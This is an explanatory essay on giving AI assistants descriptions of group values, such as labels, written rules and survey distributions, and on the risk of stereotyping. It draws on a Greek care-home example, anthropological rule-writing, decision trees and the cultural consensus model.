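# Descriptive models of group values as inputs to AI behavior, and the risk of stereotyping

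## What a descriptive model of group values is and why it is given to an AI system

A descriptive model of group values is an explicit statement of what the members of a group consider important or proper. It may consist of rules, numbers or prose, and it does not include a judgment about whether the group is right. Anthropologists and survey researchers have long produced such statements. Developers now also give them to AI systems, especially the language models behind chat assistants. These models learn from huge collections of text to predict what words come next. Developers provide the descriptions to serve people whose values differ from the ones a system shows by default, but the descriptions can also lead the system to assume that a person is typical of her group.

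### One question, four inputs

A woman asks an AI assistant whether her ageing father should move into a care home. The assistant knows only that she lives in Greece and is Orthodox.

If the developers have supplied no group information and the two facts do not affect the answer, it depends on the model's defaults. It will probably cover the father's medical needs, the cost, nearby homes and the strain on the daughter. That is a sensible list, but weighing her own life against her father's wish to stay put already involves a judgement about values.

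If the only addition is a group label, such as "the user is Greek Orthodox", the model infers her values from whatever its training text associates with those words. It might assume that a care home would shame the family, and might suggest that she talk to her priest. The assumption is hard to check because no one wrote it down.

A written rule makes an assumption about a group's values explicit. For example, developers might write, "Greek Orthodox families expect children to look after ageing parents; suggest care at home first." A Greek reader can at least object to this rule, but its wording would be the same whether 55% or 95% of Greeks held the view.

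A survey distribution supplies the missing numbers. The World Values Survey is a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, records how 1,200 people in Greece responded in 2017 to the statement that children have a duty to take care of an ill parent. Of these, 17.3% agreed strongly, 42.6% agreed, 23.4% neither agreed nor disagreed, 13.9% disagreed and 2.3% disagreed strongly. These percentages come from raw sample counts and are not estimates for the whole country. With such figures in its prompt, the assistant could tell the woman that many people around her feel this duty and many do not, and that she would not be alone either way.

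Knowing her religion adds very little to knowing her country. IHSN lists 1,096 of the same 1,200 people as Orthodox, which leaves 104 others. Of the 1,200, 719 agreed with the duty. If all 104 others agreed, 615 Orthodox respondents did too; if none of the 104 agreed, all 719 were Orthodox. So between 56% and 66% of the Orthodox respondents agreed, compared with 60% of the whole sample. Knowing that she is Orthodox also doesn't tell us how much religion matters to her. In *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025), a report on the next round by the Greek non-profit diaNEOsis, 38.9% of respondents called religion very important in their lives and about 30% gave it little or no importance.

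Researchers use similar steps when they test models. *NormAd* (2024), a framework for measuring how well language models adapt to different cultures, gives the model a country, a country and a value, or a rule of thumb.

### The terms

A value is something a person considers important and that guides what they do. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the early language model GPT-3, describes values using the philosopher John Dewey's phrase "what we hold dear". A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a particular kind of situation. For example, *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of how models handle cultural cues in health questions, includes a norm for Chinese users that a person involves the family in medical decisions and may let a senior relative make the final decision. It pairs this norm with the value "Collectivism and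 Filial Piety". Filial piety is the respect and care that children owe their parents.

People can share a value and still disagree about the norms that follow from it. In China in 2018, according to IHSN, 62% agreed strongly that children have a duty to care for an ill parent, and another 36.2% agreed. Yet in *Adaptations to the One-Child Policy*, a survey of young Chinese adults, 69.3% rejected the idea that sending parents to a nursing home goes against filial piety, though 70.6% said that they definitely or probably would not use one. A description that says only that "the Chinese value filial piety" would not be enough to predict either answer.

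A group is any set of people who share an attribute that someone has chosen, and the choice matters a lot. Pew Research Center found that 60% of people in the Indian state of Karnataka think sons should have primary responsibility for ageing parents, compared with 25% in neighbouring Kerala, so a single figure for "Indians" would not accurately describe either state.

Conditioning means giving a system information, in its prompt or its training, that changes the probabilities of its answers. P(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. When the prompt also contains an attribute a, such as "Greek Orthodox", the probability becomes P(y | x, a). The label, the rule and the survey table are three ways of supplying the attribute, and their effects can differ widely even when all three concern the same people.

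Stereotyping here means applying a generalisation about a group, even a true one, to a member without due regard to evidence about that person. Essentialism is the belief that such generalisations hold because members of the group share a fixed underlying nature that explains what they think and do. An assistant can stereotype the Greek daughter without holding that belief, by giving too little weight to what she says about herself. An essentialist would also count her as less truly Greek if she chose the care home, when she may just be one of the 16% who disagreed with the duty. Essentialism also makes old descriptions look permanently valid, even though a group's values can change. In Greece, the average importance of God in people's lives fell from 8.1 out of 10 in 2017 to 7 in 2025, according to diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026).

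### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Most members value X" is a factual claim about a group that a survey can support or refute. Johnson and colleagues cite four conditions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede set for statements about national character: the statement describes and does not evaluate, several independent sources can verify it, it holds for a statistical majority, and it marks a respect in which the nation differs from others. "Greeks think children must care for an ill parent" meets three of these conditions, since it is descriptive, about 60% of the sample agreed with it, and other countries differ. The Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post Christian Europe* reprints a map on which agreement with a similarly worded statement about long-term care ranges from 93% in Georgia to 16% in the Netherlands. If a second source verified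 the Greek statement, it would meet all four conditions, even though about 40% of the sample did not endorse it.

"This member values X" is a claim about one person, and the group figure can only indicate how likely it is to be true. If the survey is reliable and nothing else is known about the daughter, the chance that she accepts the duty is only about 60%. For a user in China, the same reasoning gives 98%.

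Combining more attributes by intuition does not reliably make a guess about someone's values more accurate. *The Connections between Attitudes towards Nursing Home Placement, Intergenerational Solidarity* covers 126 Arab Muslim university students in Israel, each with one parent and one grandparent. The researchers expected younger generations and more educated people to view nursing homes more favourably, but the students, who were the youngest and best educated of the three generations, were the most opposed. An assistant that assumed the students were modern, and so comfortable with care homes, because they were young and at university would have predicted the opposite of what the study found.

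"The system should act on X" is a different sort of claim, because it concerns what ought to happen. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, traces the distinction to David Hume's point about "is" and "ought", and warns that people who move from description to prescription can introduce unstated normative assumptions. Suppose the daughter does believe that she must care for her father. The assistant could help her organise care at home, suggest that a good care home might satisfy the duty, or ask what her father wants. Her belief does not determine which of these the assistant should do, and a survey cannot establish whether the assistant should defer to her belief at all, because that is a moral question.

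A description of her values contains nothing about the father's. Ilinca and Simmons (2022), in *The time to care about care*, asked people across the European Union what care they would want for themselves, and only 10% preferred a residential home. In Malta, 7% preferred one, but nearly 30% expected to end up in one. The sample was 77% women and nearly 70% graduates, so the exact shares may not be representative. Still, what children think they owe, what parents want and what families end up doing are different things, and a developer with a table for the first may be tempted to use it for all three.

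Real instructions do run the claims together. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how safely language models answer children, includes grading notes for several countries. One note for China begins with the statement that filial piety is important in family relationships, then instructs graders, for questions about family conflict, to "penalize responses that coach the child to defy or directly confront parents". The note goes directly from the first claim to the third, with no mention of whether the child's own family prizes filial piety.

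There may be a good reason for the instruction, since a child who confronts an angry parent can end up worse off, but that reason concerns safety and would also apply in many families that don't value filial piety. Other notes in the same list handle the gap better. According to one, many Chinese children under twelve have no siblings, so the AI shouldn't assume that a brother or sister can help. Here the fact about the group removes an assumption about the child without adding a new one. Another note has the AI consider halal rules only when the conversation contains signs that the child is Hui Muslim.

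### Three kinds of pluralism

The amount and form of description a system needs depend on how its developers want it to handle disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three aims: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it gives every reasonable answer to a question instead of picking one. Such a model would give the daughter the reasons people have for choosing family care at home, paid help at home or a residential place.

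This requires a list of the positions that people hold, but no information about which one is hers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers build the list by surveying a population, grouping similar answers together, and setting a minimum level of support. A minimum of 10% would keep "disagree" and drop "disagree strongly" from the five Greek answers. The method can also produce false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues therefore propose that a model state how much support each answer has, which requires figures as well as the list.

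Under steerable pluralism, the model gives a single answer that is consistent with, or follows from, a specified attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or a culture. The description of that attribute therefore has to be specific enough to guide the answer. "She believes that she must care for her father at home herself" is specific enough, but "Greek Orthodox" is too broad on this question because the group splits 60–23–16, so almost any answer could be faithful to it. Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma whereas a population may allow several, and they warn that attributes defined too broadly risk stereotyping people or flattening their views. Someone also has to decide which attributes are off limits.

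Distributional pluralism has the strictest data requirements. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population G if, for each question x, its probability P(y | x) of giving answer y equals the share of G that gives that answer. Developers therefore need a table of these shares. To match the Greek sample (leaving out the few who gave no answer), a model asked the duty question 1,000 times would have to answer "agree strongly" about 174 times, "agree" 428 times, the middle option 235 times, "disagree" 140 times and "disagree strongly" 23 times. Developers can measure the mismatch with a statistical distance between the model's shares and the sample's.

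Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a population or for testing a questionnaire before sending it to real people. It would be a bizarre way to advise the daughter, because in roughly one conversation in six the model would tell her that she has no such duty, and the answer she got would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism is unsuitable where behaviour needs tight control, and that a model with this property will repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. They add that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions at once.

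For an assistant with a single user, the relevant aims are therefore mostly the first two. Survey tables can still help with both, because they show which positions belong on the list and how much views vary among people who share a group label.

### Why supply such a description at all

A language model given no group information is still not neutral, because it picks up values from its training text, and some people write far more of that text than others. Johnson and colleagues report that over 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, the first language of about 5% of the world's population. Training on the whole internet would not have fixed this, since large parts of humanity were not online. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but the problem persists in newer models. Jeripity Venkata (2026) found in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that three much newer models gave more individualist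 advice on personal dilemmas than local survey answers would predict.

Later stages of training can further narrow the range of views a model expresses. Developers commonly adjust a model with human ratings of its answers, and Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual method fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between raters as noise. A model that can't be steered away from that average is of limited use to people who don't share it. So even if the model has no group information when it answers the Greek daughter, its answer still reflects somebody's view of what children owe their parents. She or a critic could at least inspect and dispute an explicit description.

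That argument shows that the default is not neutral, but not that a group description is the best remedy. The assistant could ask the daughter what she and her father want, and her answer would be more useful than anything in the survey. Group information is most valuable before she has said much, or where asking is impossible, as with a leaflet or a help page for a whole country. Its value also varies with the question and the place. Learning that a user is Georgian or Dutch greatly changes the odds that they believe in a duty to care for parents, while learning that a Greek user is Orthodox hardly changes those odds.

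A system with such a description may treat the daughter as the average Greek Orthodox daughter and give too little weight to what she says about herself. The description may also come from what outsiders say about Greeks, in which case it will be wrong about the average too.

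## Writing a community's values down as rules

The Greek assistant's one-line rule, "suggest care at home first", follows an old approach in anthropology. In the 1950s a group of young American anthropologists began to argue that an ethnography, the written description of a people, should work like the grammar of a language. Ward Goodenough held that a society's culture is whatever someone has to know or believe to act in ways its members accept. Charles Frake described culture as a shared code, "a set of rules for the socially appropriate construction and interpretation of messages" (quoted in Appell, 1973, *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*). A stranger who learned the code could in principle behave properly in situations the ethnography never mentioned, just as someone who has learned a grammar can form new sentences.

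Much of the appeal of such a description was that it could turn out to be wrong. Goodenough worked on Truk, a group of Pacific islands now called Chuuk, and wrote rules for where married couples live. *Cognition as a Residual Category in Anthropology* (Cole, Glick and colleagues, 1978) recounts how he proposed to check them. The ethnographer predicts where real couples will settle, or invents couples and sees whether islanders make the same predictions. Inventing couples lets the ethnographer change one circumstance at a time.

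The rules also had to use the members' own categories, which meant asking the members. Harris, a critic of the movement, gives an example in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (1976). In a small Brazilian town, he saw children walking to school in one shoe. The children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but siblings were sharing a pair to save money. Without asking, the obvious guess was that the children liked going barefoot.

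### Decision trees and expert systems

Other anthropologists soon turned such rules into step-by-step models of decisions. Cole and colleagues describe one by William Geoghegan, who worked among the Eastern Samal of the Philippines. He took his residence rules from one main informant, applied them to facts about the rest of the population, and predicted where people lived with only a small error.

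Christina Gladwin modelled how Mfantse fish sellers in Ghana decided whether to take their fish to market, and to which one. Her model accounted for 90% of the variance in their trips. It assumed that sellers worked out the chance of a good market from the market's condition the day before. Naomi Quinn, who interviewed sellers in a neighbouring village, objected that none of them mentioned this calculation. She proposed a model closer to what they said but didn't test it against actual trips.

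A set of rules can predict what people do without containing anyone's reasons. In the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition's *A Conversation on Cognitive Anthropology with Charles O. Frake*, recorded in 1977, the psychologist Michael Cole compared this to a physicist who predicts electrons by imagining where he would go if he were one. He might get the distribution right, but nobody would conclude that electrons think as he does. The difference hardly matters for forecasting how much fish reaches a market, but it matters a great deal when an assistant tells a woman what her community considers proper, because she may repeat the assistant's explanation to her relatives.

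Gladwin described her method in a 1989 handbook, *Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling*. The researcher interviews people about a decision they have actually made, such as whether to buy a meal plan at a student dormitory, and draws each person's criteria as a tree of yes/no questions. The researcher then merges the trees into one for the group and tests it on new people. According to Ryan and Bernard, studies usually involve 20 to 60 interviews, with separate samples for building and testing the model. Researchers still use the method. *A Decision Tree Model for Breast Reconstruction of Women with Breast Cancer* kept the women's own words and categories in the individual trees before combining them.

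Merging the decision trees is the weak step. In *Readings :: Ethnographic Decision Tree Modeling*, Spinuzzi (2021) points out that Gladwin tells the analyst to combine the trees "in a logical fashion" while staying faithful to each, which leaves much to the analyst's judgment. Spinuzzi also worries that the trees rest on interviews alone, and so record how people remember or reconstruct their decisions.

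By then anthropologists had also taken up expert systems, the fashionable AI of the 1980s, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and drew conclusions from them. A 1987 fieldwork textbook even treated a whole ethnography as an expert system, a database that anyone curious about its subject could consult. Benfer (1989), in *Individual Differences in Rule-Based Systems of Knowledge with Behavioral Implications*, described small systems for health care choices and a larger one to predict land management in the southern Andes. Each rule had a confidence value, a number for how far to trust it. Benfer regarded differences between informants as knowledge in their own right and as a source for the confidence values.

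### A program that drummers could correct

James Kippen and Bernard Bel went furthest in letting members judge the rules. They studied the tabla, a pair of drums used across North India, whose players improvise by rearranging strings of strokes. Each stroke has a spoken syllable, such as *dha* or *ti*, so a phrase can be typed and recited. For *Can the computer help resolve the problem of ethnographic description?* (1989), they wrote rules for building phrases and ran them on an Apple IIc, which was small enough to take into the field. The program produced a phrase, the analyst recited it, and an expert musician accepted or rejected it.

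At first the program chose between rules at random, and the results often weren't credible as music. Kippen and Bel then gave each rule a weight. If four rules could fill the same slot, with weights of 100, 100, 50 and 50, the program chose each of the last two one time in six. They could estimate the weights from a real performance by counting how often each rule was needed to analyse it. A rule that never came up got a weight of zero. It could be wrong, or nobody might have tried it yet, so they sometimes raised its weight to make the program produce new phrases for the musician to judge.

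In the reverse test, a musician proposed a phrase and the program had to decide whether its rules allowed it. Both tests are necessary because rules can be too loose, producing phrases that no player would accept, or too tight, excluding phrases that players use. The same is true of rules about values. A rule such as "Children care for their parents at home" might never lead to advice that offends a Greek family, yet still exclude much of what Greek families consider decent.

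Kippen and Bel ended up with about 20 working grammars, and experts often judged the computer's variations excellent. But when a musician rejected a phrase, there was no straightforward way to tell how to repair the rules. Some musicians also began to change their own ideas about the music to try something new. Kippen and Bel couldn't separate what the musicians knew from what they themselves had assumed when they wrote the first rules, and they concluded that the informant and analyst always construct a grammar together.

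Drumming was a favourable case, much tidier than a subject like what people owe their ageing parents. Kippen and Bel thought it suitable because the knowledge involved is bounded and reasonably consistent. Read (2006), in *Kinship Algebra Expert System (KAES)*, had even more success with words for relatives, which were so logical that his program needed less and less expert guidance.

### A rule set for the care home

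Suppose a researcher wants to improve on the Greek assistant's one-line rule. (The interviews and numbers here are invented.) He asks a dozen Greek carers how they decided, and most give some version of "if a parent can no longer live alone, a child looks after them at home". He then asks what would have changed their minds.

Real carers have plenty of answers to that. *Motivations for being informal carers of people living with dementia*, a review of interview studies, summarises one by Chang and colleagues from 2011. Carers in it saw a care home as a violation of filial piety, but their decisions also depended on money, the older person's wishes, disagreements in the family, distrust of the homes and a shortage of places. After similar answers, the Greek rules might become:

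- If the parent can no longer live alone and a child lives nearby, then the child provides care at home.
- If no child lives nearby and the family can pay, then the family hires live-in help.
- If no child lives nearby and the family cannot pay, then a care home is acceptable.

To test the first rule, the researcher invents five families in which a child lives nearby. He asks twelve new carers whether care at home would be the proper choice for each family. The rule correctly predicts 48 of their 60 judgements, or 80%.

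One of the twelve endorsed the rule in her interview and has already moved her own mother into a care home, because she was too exhausted to continue. *Deciding upon Transition to Residential Care for Persons Living with Dementia* describes real carers in her position, from Iranian families in Sweden, who all said they were too tired to keep caring for their relatives at home. They knew their relatives did not want to move, so they left them out of the decision.

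The researcher could add an exception for exhausted carers, attach a confidence value of 0.8 to the rule, or write a second set of rules. The right choice depends on which cases the 12 wrong predictions involve.

If all 12 judgements that break the rule concern the same invented family, one in which the daughter is worn out, then every carer agrees that the rule doesn't apply to that family. Adding an exception for such cases makes the rule fit all 60 judgements. If instead three carers each rejected the rule in four of the five cases, an exception would be a mistake. The rule fits every judgement by the other nine carers but only one in five by these three. They probably follow another principle, such as that the parent's own wishes come first, so they need their own rules. Benfer draws a similar contrast between systems built around a model response and systems in which different people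 can reach different answers by different paths.

The figure 0.8 is a fair description on its own only if the misses are scattered, with no pattern by family or by carer. But it is arithmetically correct in all three situations, so a developer who starts with the number may never look for a pattern. It is also ambiguous, since it could mean that 80% of people follow the rule or that everyone follows it in 80% of cases.

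The choice changes what the assistant can do for the daughter. With an exception for exhaustion, it can ask her how she is coping. With a second rule set, it has reason to find out what her father wants. A bare 0.8 gives it a reason to hedge but no question to ask. With enough exceptions, however, the researcher can fit any 60 judgements, so he has to test each new exception on carers who had no part in suggesting it.

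### Rules written for language models

Builders of norm collections for language models still write norms down as rules, but they have dropped most of the fieldwork. NormBank, from 2023, holds about 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting, the roles of the people in it and other circumstances. CultureBank, from 2024, gathers descriptions of customs from comments on TikTok and Reddit. This gives it broad coverage, but nobody does long-term fieldwork to check whether the commenters are right.

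NormAd, from the same year, tests whether a model can apply a norm once it has one. The model reads roughly 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and judges whether a character behaved acceptably in each. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, report that the best model in the original tests reached about 82% accuracy even with the relevant norm in its prompt, against about 95% for people. That model was Mistral-7B, which is very small and outdated, so the 82% doesn't show how well current systems would do. Models did better on stories in which people kept to a norm than on stories in which they broke it, perhaps because they tend to assume that a character's behavior is acceptable.

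CulturalBench, another test that Plum and colleagues describe, has 1,696 human-written questions covering 45 regions. It exposed a weakness that a list of rules can easily make worse. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model might answer only "chopsticks", but the full answer includes spoons and forks, depending on the context. The rule "The Chinese eat with chopsticks" is true, but a model that relies on it alone gets the question wrong.

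Some of the later lists include more of the conditions under which a rule applies. One grading note, for example, applies halal rules only when a child has given signs of being Hui Muslim, a kind of condition Goodenough would have recognized.

Plum and colleagues want to bring local people back in as judges. They propose to choose areas of life in which cultures differ, such as family or work, and prompt a language model to describe the norms in several countries and languages. Annotators who know the culture mark each description as true or not true. The researchers then distil the true ones into short value statements, and annotators judge whether each statement is true of the culture, how important the value is there, and whether the statement is specific enough to be useful without being too narrow. The researchers train a model further on the statements that pass, then repeat the original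 prompts and check whether annotators now mark more of the answers as true. Plum and colleagues have no results from this plan yet.

The three judgements catch different faults, all of which a single true/false question would miss. "Greeks value family" is true and important but too vague to help with the care-home decision. "A daughter in Patras should visit her father on Sundays" could be true of many families but is too narrow to be worth storing. A statement about table manners might be true and specific but hardly matter to anyone.

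Truth is the hardest of the three to judge. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether "Greeks believe that children must care for an ill parent" is true when about 60% of the survey sample agreed, and Plum and colleagues set no threshold or procedure for that case. They list sensitivity to variation within a culture as a sign of good cultural reasoning, so it would be natural to ask annotators what share of people would accept each statement. Annotators can also strike out false statements from the descriptions a model drafts, but they have no step for adding what the model left out, whereas Kippen and Bel's musicians could propose their own phrases.

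### What written rules miss

Members who disagree with a written rule can point to the exact line they think is wrong. Kippen and Bel found that following the program's analysis of a phrase step by step was the most effective way to expose faults in a grammar. A Greek daughter can similarly point to the condition "if a child lives nearby". But this helps only if someone with the authority to change the rules shows them to her, and system prompts are usually hidden from users.

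The rules depend heavily on who supplies them. Harris notes that an anthropologist may get different rules from officials than from their workers, from men than from women, and from landowners than from peasants. On the care home, the obvious split is between the daughters who provide the care and their brothers. Geoghegan needed only one informant because the Eastern Samal largely agreed on where couples should live. Where people disagree, a researcher needs to measure the disagreement. The cultural consensus model is a statistical method for doing this, and it infers shared answers from agreement between informants.

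Informants also tidy up what they say. Kippen and Bel could model the music that masters taught in lessons much more easily than the music they played in concerts. The lesson music was simple and idealised, partly because the masters seemed to know that this fixed form would withstand competitors' scrutiny. Carers also face scrutiny. *The experiences of East Asian dementia caregivers in filial culture*, a review of earlier studies, reports that most carers equated using a nursing home with unfilial conduct, and that those who considered one faced criticism from the wider family. A carer in that position has good reason to give an interviewer a more respectable account.

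Interviews can also miss how people cope with situations outside the rules. Cole and colleagues describe how Thomas Gladwin studied canoe navigators in Micronesia. After long interviews and a few short voyages, he concluded that their knowledge was a closed system, learned by rote and tied to local conditions. David Lewis then went on long trips with navigators to unfamiliar waters. When they were taken far off course, the navigators worked out where they were from the stars and waves and found the way home. A rule book based on the interviews would have been accurate for ordinary trips but useless when navigators most needed skill. Anthropologists who write "thick description", which records what an act means in its setting, try to preserve some of what such a rule book leaves out.

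A written rule can also go out of date. Goodenough and another anthropologist, John Fischer, both took censuses on Truk and classified the same households differently. When married men lived with their fathers, Fischer recorded residence with the father's family, but Goodenough recorded residence with the mother's brother's kin, even where that uncle lived elsewhere. He reasoned that the Trukese, who traditionally traced descent through women, could not be following a rule of living with fathers. Harris cites Glenn Petersen's reply that residence on Truk was in fact changing, which made Fischer's reading at least as good. Goodenough had used the old rule to interpret evidence that might have shown it was out of date. A language model with a fixed list of norms could similarly misread a user's care-home plans as a lapse from tradition when her whole generation no longer follows that tradition.

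Harris goes further and denies that knowing people's rules allows accurate predictions of what they do. Geoghegan's and Christina Gladwin's results suggest that this is too strong. Their models predicted well, but they also took in practical facts, such as a person's status or the state of the market yesterday. Bare ideals do much worse. Frake's example, in his conversation with the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition, was a pair of villages in the Italian Alps that John Cole and Eric Wolf had studied. In the German-speaking village the ideal was that one son inherits the whole farm. In the other, whose people spoke a Romance language and thought of themselves as Italian, all the children were supposed to get a share. Land was so scarce that strict division would have left tiny plots, and strict non-division would have left most people starving. Each village therefore broke its own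 rule about half the time, and the two ended up doing the same thing. (Frake admitted that he was exaggerating a little.)

The rules still affected how people saw the division of land. When a family divided its land, the Italians thought this was right, while the Germans thought the circumstances left no alternative. Frake thought that people appeal to rules to explain their conduct, and that the rules don't cause it. If he is right, a rule about ageing parents is a poor predictor of whether the Greek daughter will choose the care home. It is a much better predictor of what her aunts will say if she does, and whether she will feel she owes them an explanation.

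## Estimating shared values from informants and surveys

When informants disagree about what their community considers proper, an anthropologist has to work out both what the community's answer is and which informants know it. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the informants' answers alone. Its cultural consensus model uses the fact that people who have learned the same answers agree often, while those who haven't agree with others only by chance.

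### From agreement to competence

Suppose a researcher asks Greek carers a list of true/false questions about the proper care of ageing parents. The model assumes that the group shares one answer to each question, which counts as correct. It also assumes that informants answer independently, so any agreement between them comes from their knowledge of the shared answers. Finally, it assumes that a given informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Romney and colleagues call this probability the informant's competence, D.

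An informant with competence D knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses at random among the L options, so she answers correctly with probability D + (1 − D)/L. With five options and a competence of 0.7, that is 0.7 + 0.06, or 0.76.

The researcher has no answer key, so he can't observe that figure, but he can count how often two informants match. Informants i and j both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. So their match rate m is:

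m = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Rearranging this gives the match rate corrected for guessing, which equals the product of their competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L·m − 1)/(L − 1)

With two options, the right-hand side is 2m − 1. Two people who only guess will match half the time, and the correction turns that into zero.

One pair is not enough to separate the two competences, since a product of 0.48 could come from 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5. A third informant settles it. Say that Anna and Maria match on 74% of the statements, Anna and Nikos on 70%, and Maria and Nikos on 65%:

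- Anna × Maria = 2(0.74) − 1 = 0.48
- Anna × Nikos = 2(0.70) − 1 = 0.40
- Maria × Nikos = 2(0.65) − 1 = 0.30

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives Anna's competence squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. Her competence is therefore 0.8, so Maria's is 0.6 and Nikos's is 0.5.

No set of competences fits real match rates exactly, because the rates contain sampling noise and a larger group has far more pairs than people (41 informants form 820 pairs). The researcher finds the best-fitting set using a form of factor analysis, a technique for explaining a large table of correlations with a few numbers.

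### From competence to answers

The model then gives more competent informants more weight. For true/false questions, the weight is ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), the logarithm of the odds that the informant is right. Those odds are 9 to 1 for Anna, 4 to 1 for Maria and 3 to 1 for Nikos.

Suppose Anna marks "an exhausted daughter may use a care home" as true, and Maria and Nikos mark it as false. Their odds multiply to 12, which is more than Anna's 9, so the model's answer is "false", but with a probability of only 12/21, or 57%. A simple majority vote would give the same answer without showing how uncertain it is. If all three had agreed, the odds in favor of their answer would be 108 to 1.

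Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 general knowledge questions. The competences they inferred solely from matches between the students' answers correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the model got every answer right except one. With only four of the students, two of them weak, it still got 37 of the 40 right. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle 95% of true/false questions at 99% confidence. By that calculation, a dozen Greek carers could be more than enough, but only if they share one set of answers.

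### Checking that there is one culture

If everyone's answers reflect a single answer key, one competence score per person should reproduce the table of corrected match rates. Researchers check this with eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern in the table each successive factor explains. The first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone's score on the first factor should be positive. The usual cut-off is a ratio of 3 to 1, which *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (2026) still uses. For the students, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71.

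A set of beliefs can fail this check even when scholars have long assumed that a culture shares it. Many writers had treated it as a common belief in Latin America that some illnesses need "hot" remedies and others need "cold" ones. Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to sort 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed hot or cold remedies. The first factor explained 69% of the variance in the answers about contagion, and the second explained 8%. For hot and cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores. An ethnographer who relied on one informant could have recorded a list of hot and cold diseases that most of the informant's neighbours would have disputed.

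The same check helps with the twelve invented carers whose judgements fitted the rule "a child nearby provides care at home" 80% of the time. If all the misses concern the family with the exhausted daughter, the carers agree on all five families, so every competence is 1 and the exception is part of the shared answer. If three carers each reject the rule in four of the five cases, each of them matches each of the other nine on only one family. The corrected match rate is then 2(0.2) − 1 = −0.6. This rate should equal the product of the two carers' competences, which can't be negative if both lie between 0 and 1, so one answer key can't fit all twelve carers. Scattered misses would instead suggest a competence of about 0.6 for everyone, although five questions are far too few for a real estimate.

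Passing the check does not rule out subgroups. Ross and Medin, in *Ethnography and Experiments*, asked 130 Tzotzil Maya adults in southern Mexico to name all the trees they knew. The eigenvalue ratio was 6.0, well above the cut-off. They subtracted the agreement the model predicted from the agreement they observed, and found that men still agreed with one another more than with women. Women named more trees, especially ones they used for firewood and other household work. Part of the high consensus came from counting two people as agreeing on a tree when neither had named it. A researcher could likewise find a clear Greek consensus on the care home and still miss a consistent difference between daughters and sons.

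### Competence without correctness

"Competence" is a misleading word for values because the score measures agreement with the group's answer, whether or not that answer is good. In the student test, the only question the model got wrong was whether an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. He hadn't, but most of the students thought he had, so a student who answered correctly got a slightly lower competence score.

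Answers about who appeared in *Spartacus* can be checked against a cast list, but there is no similar record for whether a tired daughter may move her father into a care home. A daughter who disagrees with the consensus therefore gets a low score without having made a mistake.

How low she scores depends on the wording of the question. She may score very well if the researcher asks what people in her town consider proper, since she may know exactly what her aunts would say, but she scores badly if he asks what she herself considers proper. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* describes the method as assessing how much a person "conforms to or knows about" the consensus. Conforming to a group's values is different from knowing about them, so a developer needs to know which of the two the survey measured.

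The same paper notes that researchers can use the scores to remove participants who depart too far from the consensus. That makes sense for someone who ticked boxes at random, but in a study of values it would remove dissenters and make the community look more united than it is. The weighting has a milder version of the same effect, because people who often disagree with the group count for less on every question.

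Romney and colleagues say that the model is for shared beliefs and that "preference" data need a different kind of model. It is reasonable to use the model for norms, as *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* did with 392 people's responses to statements about their community's norms. The model is less suited to questions about what people personally want or believe, because these may have no shared answer.

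### What a survey records

Most questions in the World Values Survey are personal. The survey began in 1981, and its teams try to interview a representative sample of adults in each participating country about every five years. In the 2017–2022 round, they aimed for the equivalent of a simple random sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* reports over 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions for that round and the European study combined. The next round began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026.

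In a sample of 1,200 people, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin is wider for smaller groups, and is nearly 10 points for the 104 Greeks in the sample who were not Orthodox. The survey's estimates are therefore much less precise for a country's minorities than for the country as a whole.

The sample also leaves out most people already living in care homes, because it covers only private households. National teams must translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so speakers of less common languages may have to answer in a second language. Most interviews are face to face, but some countries use the web, phone or post, and people may admit to unpopular views more readily on a form than to an interviewer.

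The simplest description from the survey is the full distribution of answers to a question, like the Greek figures on the duty to care for an ill parent. It keeps the minority answers that a single consensus answer would leave out, but it loses the links between one person's answers to different questions.

A country might split evenly on each of four yes/no questions because half the people answer yes, yes, no, no and the other half no, no, yes, yes, or because everyone answers at random. Both cases produce the same percentages, but the consensus model can distinguish the two opposed camps from the random answers. When there are two camps, people from opposite camps never match, which gives them a corrected match rate of −1, and half the scores on the first factor are negative.

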